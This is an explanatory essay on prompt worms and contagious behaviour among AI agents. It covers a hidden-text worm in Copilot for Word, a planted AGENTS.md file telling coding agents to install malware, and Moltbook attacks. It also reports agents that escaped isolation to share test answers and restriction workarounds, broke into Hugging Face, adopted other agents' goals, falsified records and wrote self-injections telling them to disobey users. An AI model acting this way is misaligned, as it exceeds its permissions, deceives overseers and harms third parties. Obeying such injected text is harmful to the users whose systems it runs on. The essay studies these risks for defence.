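Security experts argued about this kind of concentration long before language models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft, whose Windows then made up 94% of consumer operating-system sales in the United States by one estimate. The paper explained that spare computers help against random breakdowns, but a worm can infect the spares too if they all have the same flaw. It therefore recommended using different systems, as farmers plant several crops in case of blight.

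A common product suffers from malware for two reasons, as Freedom to Tinker (2004) explained. Attackers prefer it as a target, and once an infection starts, each attempt to spread is more likely to find a vulnerable machine. The herd formula can express the second effect. Suppose that a worm works on only one model, which a share m of agents use, and that R0 is what the reproduction number would be if every agent used it. All the other agents are then immune, and the worm can grow if

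R0 × m > 1

With an R0 of 2, three equally common models would be enough to stop any worm that works on just one of them, since 2 × 1/3 is less than 1. With an R0 of 32, it would take at least 32. Three large model families therefore offer good protection against a worm with a low R0 but very little against one with a high R0.

Critics of the 2003 report had made a similar point without the formula. Bradner (2004) accepted that monocultures were dangerous but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three suitable operating systems for personal computers. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later wrote in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that "two is little better than one". A mixed network can even be less secure, because an attacker can get in through the weakest system.

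Schneier also pointed out that identical software runs in different surroundings. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because some computers had up-to-date antivirus software or sat inside closed networks. Two agents with the same model may likewise have different instructions, tools and contacts. In a debate with Geer, Dave Aucsmith objected to the cost of diversity (Geer and Aucsmith (2003), in *Monoculture*). An airline, for example, does not buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault in one, because a standard fleet is cheaper to run and maintain.

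Different models may also share weaknesses. The same basic attacks worked on all five models in AgentWorm, with success rates from 40% to 84%, so changing models would have lowered R0 without making any group immune. Wang and Saxena cite a study of prediction markets in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Counting model families therefore probably overstates the protection from diversity.

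A workshop for the US Air Force looked for a way to keep the advantages of uniform software. Its report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into those that exploit bad settings, software flaws, and misplaced trust between computers. Uniformity helps against bad settings, because experts can choose one safe configuration for everyone. It makes software flaws more dangerous, but programs can randomise each computer's memory layout so that an attack written for one machine crashes on another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture with this automated diversity is a sensible defence.

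Only part of this advice suits agents. Sandboxing them by default would help every owner who never changes the settings. Randomising an agent's prompt would probably do less than randomising memory addresses, because a plain-language request can survive rewording. A code worm may fail if an address is off by one byte. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a system that optimises payloads to survive summaries and paraphrases. Random changes to the prompt might work better against adversarial strings that depend on exact wording.

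Shared weaknesses can also cause trouble without any infection, and herd protection is then useless. Wang and Saxena showed three models a fake news headline about a stock, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The agents all reacted to the same news rather than infecting one another, so making some of them immune would have reduced the selling without shielding the others. A simulated version of the trading pause that US exchanges use never started in 300 runs. The crashes stopped when the researchers added automatic halts and strict loss limits that worked without input from the model.

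## What has been seen outside the laboratory

As of 5 December 2026, no public report appears to document a prompt worm spreading by itself between agents in ordinary use. A company could know of a case it has not disclosed, or a little-read report could exist. Public reports do describe a working worm that a researcher demonstrated in a commercial product, and several incidents that partly resemble a prompt worm.

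| Case | What spread | What made the copies | Did later cases come from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Word | Hidden text in documents | The writing assistant | Yes, in a demonstration |
| Moltbook | Posts, some of them containing attacks | Unclear: agents, people or shared instructions | Not established |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | A program | The program itself | Yes, but these are code worms |
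| Planted AGENTS.md file | A text file | Unknown, possibly a website | No onward spread reported |
| OpenAI agents' message boards | Strategies, requests and goals | Agents writing to shared sites | In part |
| Self-written instructions | A paragraph in a summary | The model writing the summary | Passed on once, then lost |

### A worm in Copilot for Word

In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed a prompt worm that could spread through Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the worm was text hidden from human readers in a document. When somebody used the document as source material for a new report, Copilot halved the financial figures in the report and copied the hidden text into it. The new report could then infect others, even after the original was gone. Users did not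 have to pick an infected document, because Copilot could find one while searching their stored files.

The demonstration meets both conditions for self-replication, since the text caused its own copying and each copy could do the same. It does not show how far the worm would spread among people who had never heard of it. Each hop also requires somebody to draft a document, which would limit the worm's speed.

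Måløy told Microsoft about the worm on 6 March. An update to the assistant in April stopped the original wording, but a reworded version got through. Microsoft switched the assistant to a newer model on 14 July, and by the next day Måløy had got past that too. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, notes that no fix covers the whole class of attack. These repairs stopped only particular wordings, whereas the 1988 patch for fingerd stopped any worm that used the same hole.

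### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Most of its users were OpenClaw agents, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that they were also used elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools. An agent that followed instructions in a malicious post could therefore carry them into its owner's email and files. An article from that time, *The rise of Moltbook*, warned that an outbreak like the Morris worm might soon occur among agents that follow instructions and share them.

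*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collected 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents wrote in nine days. Of the attacks it identified, 3.7% were prompt injections and 31.9% were social engineering. These are shares of attacks, so they do not show what share of posts contained an injection or how many readers obeyed one. The 3.7% may also be too low, because some of the social engineering could also count as prompt injection. Under the usual definition, a philosophical appeal from a stranger is a prompt injection if it gets an agent to do something its owner never asked for.

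Adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones, which suggests that many agents read them. But a reply warning other agents about an attack also counts as engagement.

Far fewer agents took part than the site claimed to have. Its homepage at one point gave a total of more than 2.8 million, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that only 175,036, about one in 16, had written any of the posts and comments it collected. The collection covered 93% of posts and 79% of comments, so it missed some authors. An agent that only reads can catch an infection but can't pass it on through the site.

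It is also hard to know who wrote a post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* says that nothing prevented people from taking part. If two posts are identical, one agent may have copied another, a person may have posted both, or two agents may have followed the same instructions.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days and 1.3 million posts on Moltbook. Agents ignored general guidance, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they executed. More than 80% of the links they shared led to the site's own pages. Agents would probably also have ignored a worm that spread by post, unless it got into the instructions they carry out. If many agents load the same checklist, though, whoever controls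 it could change their behaviour all at once, without any agent infecting another.

Several researchers doubt that Moltbook's agents were really interacting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that their exchanges may be a shallow imitation of human ones, and *Agents in the Wild* found that only 4.1% of connections were reciprocal. A lack of real interaction offers little protection against a worm, which can spread when one agent reads another's post, even if the two never converse. The laboratory imitation of Moltbook still provides better evidence of resistance, because bred payloads there never got past the first new agent to read them.

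### How fast a worm could move

OpenClaw wakes its agents from time to time for background work, a feature called the heartbeat. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines this feature as a security risk. An agent can catch a prompt infection from a site only when it visits, so the interval between visits limits how fast an outbreak can spread.

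If agents visited every four hours, and the number infected doubled with each round of visits without slowing, one infection would grow to 175,000 within 18 rounds, or three days. With visits every half hour, it would take nine hours. At Slammer's initial rate, doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would take about two and a half minutes. Moltbook's moderators would have had time to delete posts, whereas Slammer spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

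The number need not double. Moltbook ranked posts by popularity, and moderators could pin them, so a prominent post might reach thousands of agents in one round, while most posts would reach very few.

### Code worms, planted files and coding agents

In May and June 2026 two code worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, spread through packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programmers install. According to SC World, the first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads in total. The download figure measures how popular the packages were and is a poor guide to how many computers were infected. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials. A later wave put back doors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

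The malware also used the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, so it could run again later. A prompt worm might use the same files, but this malware was an ordinary program that spread without needing a model to copy it. Administrators could fight it much as they had fought earlier worms, by withdrawing packages and replacing stolen credentials, but they also had to check the assistants' configuration files, which older worms had not used.

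In another case, malicious text reached a real agent's surroundings but is not known to have gone further. The company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in the downloads folder of a customer's machine. Coding agents read files with that name for instructions. This one looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install malware and steal login tokens. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it on both Codex and Claude Code. The company could not work out how the file had arrived but suspected a compromised website. If a website gave the same file to many visitors, the result would be a common-source outbreak.

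An earlier attack on Cline, a coding tool, shows how one injection can reach many computers without copying itself. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. A researcher, Adnan Khan, found that text in a report could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Willison recounts that Cline was slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published a version that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. The injection had to work only once, because Cline's normal distribution channel then delivered the altered version to users.

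Agents have also written injections themselves. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during tests of their hacking ability. It later found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into somebody's open-source project. It hid an injection for other coding agents in a bug report and left a fake message for whichever agent came next, but the attack failed.

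### OpenAI's message boards

The best-documented case of behaviour spreading among agents had no attacker either. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on shared infrastructure. Many then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

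Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Over 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message, and activity peaked three days later. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended, so the decline is not evidence that the agents had become resistant.

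Part of the Hugging Face incident looks like contagion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns of misbehaviour behind it. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. As in the laboratory, not every exposed agent was infected. Some read the agents' shared board, judged the activity unethical and left.

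METR could trace some of the influence. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agent runs had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. The figure also doesn't show how many of these agents would have behaved differently without the assignment.

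But the agents already had much in common before they communicated. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that had been trained to keep trying and were given an impossible task had similar reasons to look for help or a way to cheat.

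The agents may also have acquired the habit of communicating during training, which would make it more like an inherited trait than an infection. OpenAI believes the habit began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and found that unauthorised communication became more common over the course of one training run.

The boards' history fits this explanation. Agents had built a similar board during training in May. OpenAI's repairs in early July erased it, but agents started new ones on 8 July, about five hours apart. They could not have read the deleted messages, so either they came up with the idea again, or training had made them likely to build such boards, or they learned of the idea by a route nobody has identified.

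Wu and colleagues write that agents might gather on the same board because of a hidden channel, common inputs or independent discovery, and that the gathering alone isn't enough to determine which. METR's transcripts help a little, because they show agents stuck on impossible tasks noticing traces of other agents' activity. This suggests that many found the board without being told about it. Once there, they read about an attack that few would have managed alone. Shared circumstances therefore probably explain most of the arrivals, while contagion probably explains much of the recruitment that followed.

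The evidence is thinner for DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki where self-described OpenAI agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Willison's timeline, they began posting on 24 May 2026 and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. Activity dropped to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. If OpenAI had started thousands of test runs in one week and stopped them in the next, the graph of activity would look much the same as an epidemic's.

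Reuters later reported at least ten more sites. The researchers who first noticed the activity thought it probably arose because OpenAI had given the agents hard research questions and allowed them only to read the web. The technology company noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* explains the choice of DSEWiki as a focal point, an option that people or programs settle on separately because it stands out. If so, thousands of agents could have arrived without any of them telling another where to go.

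### Instructions in a model's own summaries

When an agent's context is nearly full, its software may ask the model to summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. In September 2026 the company disclosed that some models in training had occasionally added instructions to their own summaries. One model, while updating web software, ended its summary with a paragraph telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not have to obey its user.

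This resembles vertical transmission, in which a parent passes an infection to its offspring, because the next stretch of work began with the text already in its context. But the model carried on with its task without mentioning the new instructions, OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour, and a later summary left them out. OpenAI also said this happened extremely rarely, and not in the run that produced its final Astra model.

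Willison calls these self-generated prompt injections, although no third party was involved. Text like this cannot cause an epidemic by itself, because each summary has only one successor. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the text, the text would last through 20 summaries only about 12% of the time. The text could multiply if the software started several agents from the same summary, or if the model saved it in a file that other agents read.

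Models may also trust such text more than they should. Willison describes research in which models were much more likely to follow instructions that had entered their private reasoning than similar instructions from outside. Wu and colleagues also found that agents often continued harmful work when it appeared in their own history.

### What the records leave out

Health officials investigating an outbreak first agree on a case definition, which sets out who counts as a case. Prompt worms have no agreed definition. A simple one might call an agent exposed if the worm's text enters its context, and infected if it then passes on a working copy. A secondary case would be an infected agent whose copy demonstrably came from another infected agent. Måløy's documents would qualify, at least as a demonstration. The AGENTS.md file would not, because nobody has reported that it contained instructions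 to pass it on.

The message boards are harder to classify because the agents shared strategies in their own words. Wu and colleagues would count an agent as infected if it takes up a prohibited plan. The definition in *AgentWorm* requires text in a configuration file, so under it these agents would not necessarily count as infected.

Existing incident databases can't fill the gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the DSEWiki episode to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the episode with the attack on Hugging Face. Counting entries would therefore give three incidents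 instead of two, and two of the three would be in the wrong year. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving and wants AI companies to track such cases systematically.

Reports also usually lack a count of exposed agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could use several. For the Hugging Face attack, the figure of 700 out of 1,200 agents (58%) can't be treated as an infection rate, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and an unknown number may have read the board without writing anything.

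In one public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would very likely be below 0.05%. But all the attempts targeted one agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against following instructions in emails. The participants were also trying to steal a secret, so the results don't directly measure how often agents copy malicious prompts.

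The third gap is evidence that one case descends from another. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, looked for more cases after news of the DSEWiki messages broke in September 2026. He had an agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that OpenAI's agents used, and found further sites within hours. This method is good for finding cases, but it can't reliably connect them, since two copies of one model may use the same phrase without any contact. A shared mistake, like the ones in the chain letters, would be better evidence of copying.

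Ideally, investigators would have logs of what each agent read and wrote. METR had about 1,300 transcripts for the Hugging Face attack, but they were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some communication was missing from the data, a problem epidemiologists also have with hospital records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record, which a virus cannot do.

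### How to read the absence of reports

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, warns that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison agrees, and compares this to the habits that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, after NASA had ignored warnings on earlier flights without disaster.

Reports can also take months to appear. A moderator of DSEWiki noticed strange posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The public learned what they were in September, when a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective published its findings (Fortune, 2026). A team at OpenAI had seen agents using the first message board in late May, but the people who handled the security incident in July did not know how significant it was. The self-copying injections that OpenAI found in simulations on 27 June stayed unpublished until 25 September,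 according to Cross. Given these delays, a prompt worm that appeared in October 2026 could easily still be unknown in December.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google examined 2 to 3 billion pages a month on the open web and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign that attackers were sharing tools. Google's search left out social media, and neither company could see inside private mailboxes.

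The lack of public reports is still useful evidence about some kinds of outbreak. Suppose that a large, destructive email worm would have a 95% chance of becoming public within a few months, and a small, quiet one only a 20% chance. Hearing nothing should then cut the odds of a destructive outbreak to a twentieth of their previous value, but those of a quiet one only to four-fifths. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible ones, the odds of a destructive outbreak would fall further than those of a quiet one.

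Attackers may also have had little reason to build a prompt worm. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) covers a Google report from November on criminals and suspected spies who use agents to break into networks. They mostly rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, as attackers did before. As long as those methods work, the lack of a prompt worm is weaker evidence of how well agents would resist one.

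### Forecasts of an outbreak

In August 2026 the security writer Miessler predicted in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the first major AI hack could be a prompt injection worm. In his scenario, freely available models catch up with the best models of 2026 late that year or early in 2027, and by then most people have an AI reading their messages. Attackers who have spent years collecting addresses then release an injection that steals data and forwards itself to each victim's contacts. People would notice within hours and change their passwords if the attackers published the data at once, but the theft could go unnoticed for months if they used it quietly.

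Willison made a broader forecast, that coding agent security would suffer a "challenger disaster" during 2026, which need not involve a worm. In August, Willison still hoped to be wrong by the end of the year. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, worries more in *Import AI 472* about outbreaks without an attacker. Clark expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems increasingly often, and thinks this could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals.

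TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* quotes Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of TrustNet, who doubts that the worm built by Guan and colleagues will soon have an equivalent outside the laboratory. He says real company networks have old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that would get in its way. Horwitz was talking about a code worm. A prompt worm would not need to find a software flaw on each machine, but it would still have to work on agents with different models, instructions and permissions. In the same article, Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security presumes that attackers are already working on something similar to Guan and colleagues' worm.

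Developers' test results also give some grounds for doubt. Anthropic commissioned 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection against three of its models in Claude Code's automatic mode, and none succeeded. A few weeks later, Rehberger found an attack on that mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It tricked the agent into running a malicious file without giving it any malicious instructions, so it arguably was not a prompt injection. Still, it shows that a perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence of safety against new ones.

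Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker could find one text that works on many different agents and keeps working until it has spread. The 6,000 failed emails suggest this would be hard against a strong model with clear rules, but Måløy got past each of Microsoft's fixes, which suggests a determined attacker might manage it against a widely used product. Miessler's scenario extends into 2027, so the lack of an outbreak by early December 2026 is still only weak evidence against it.
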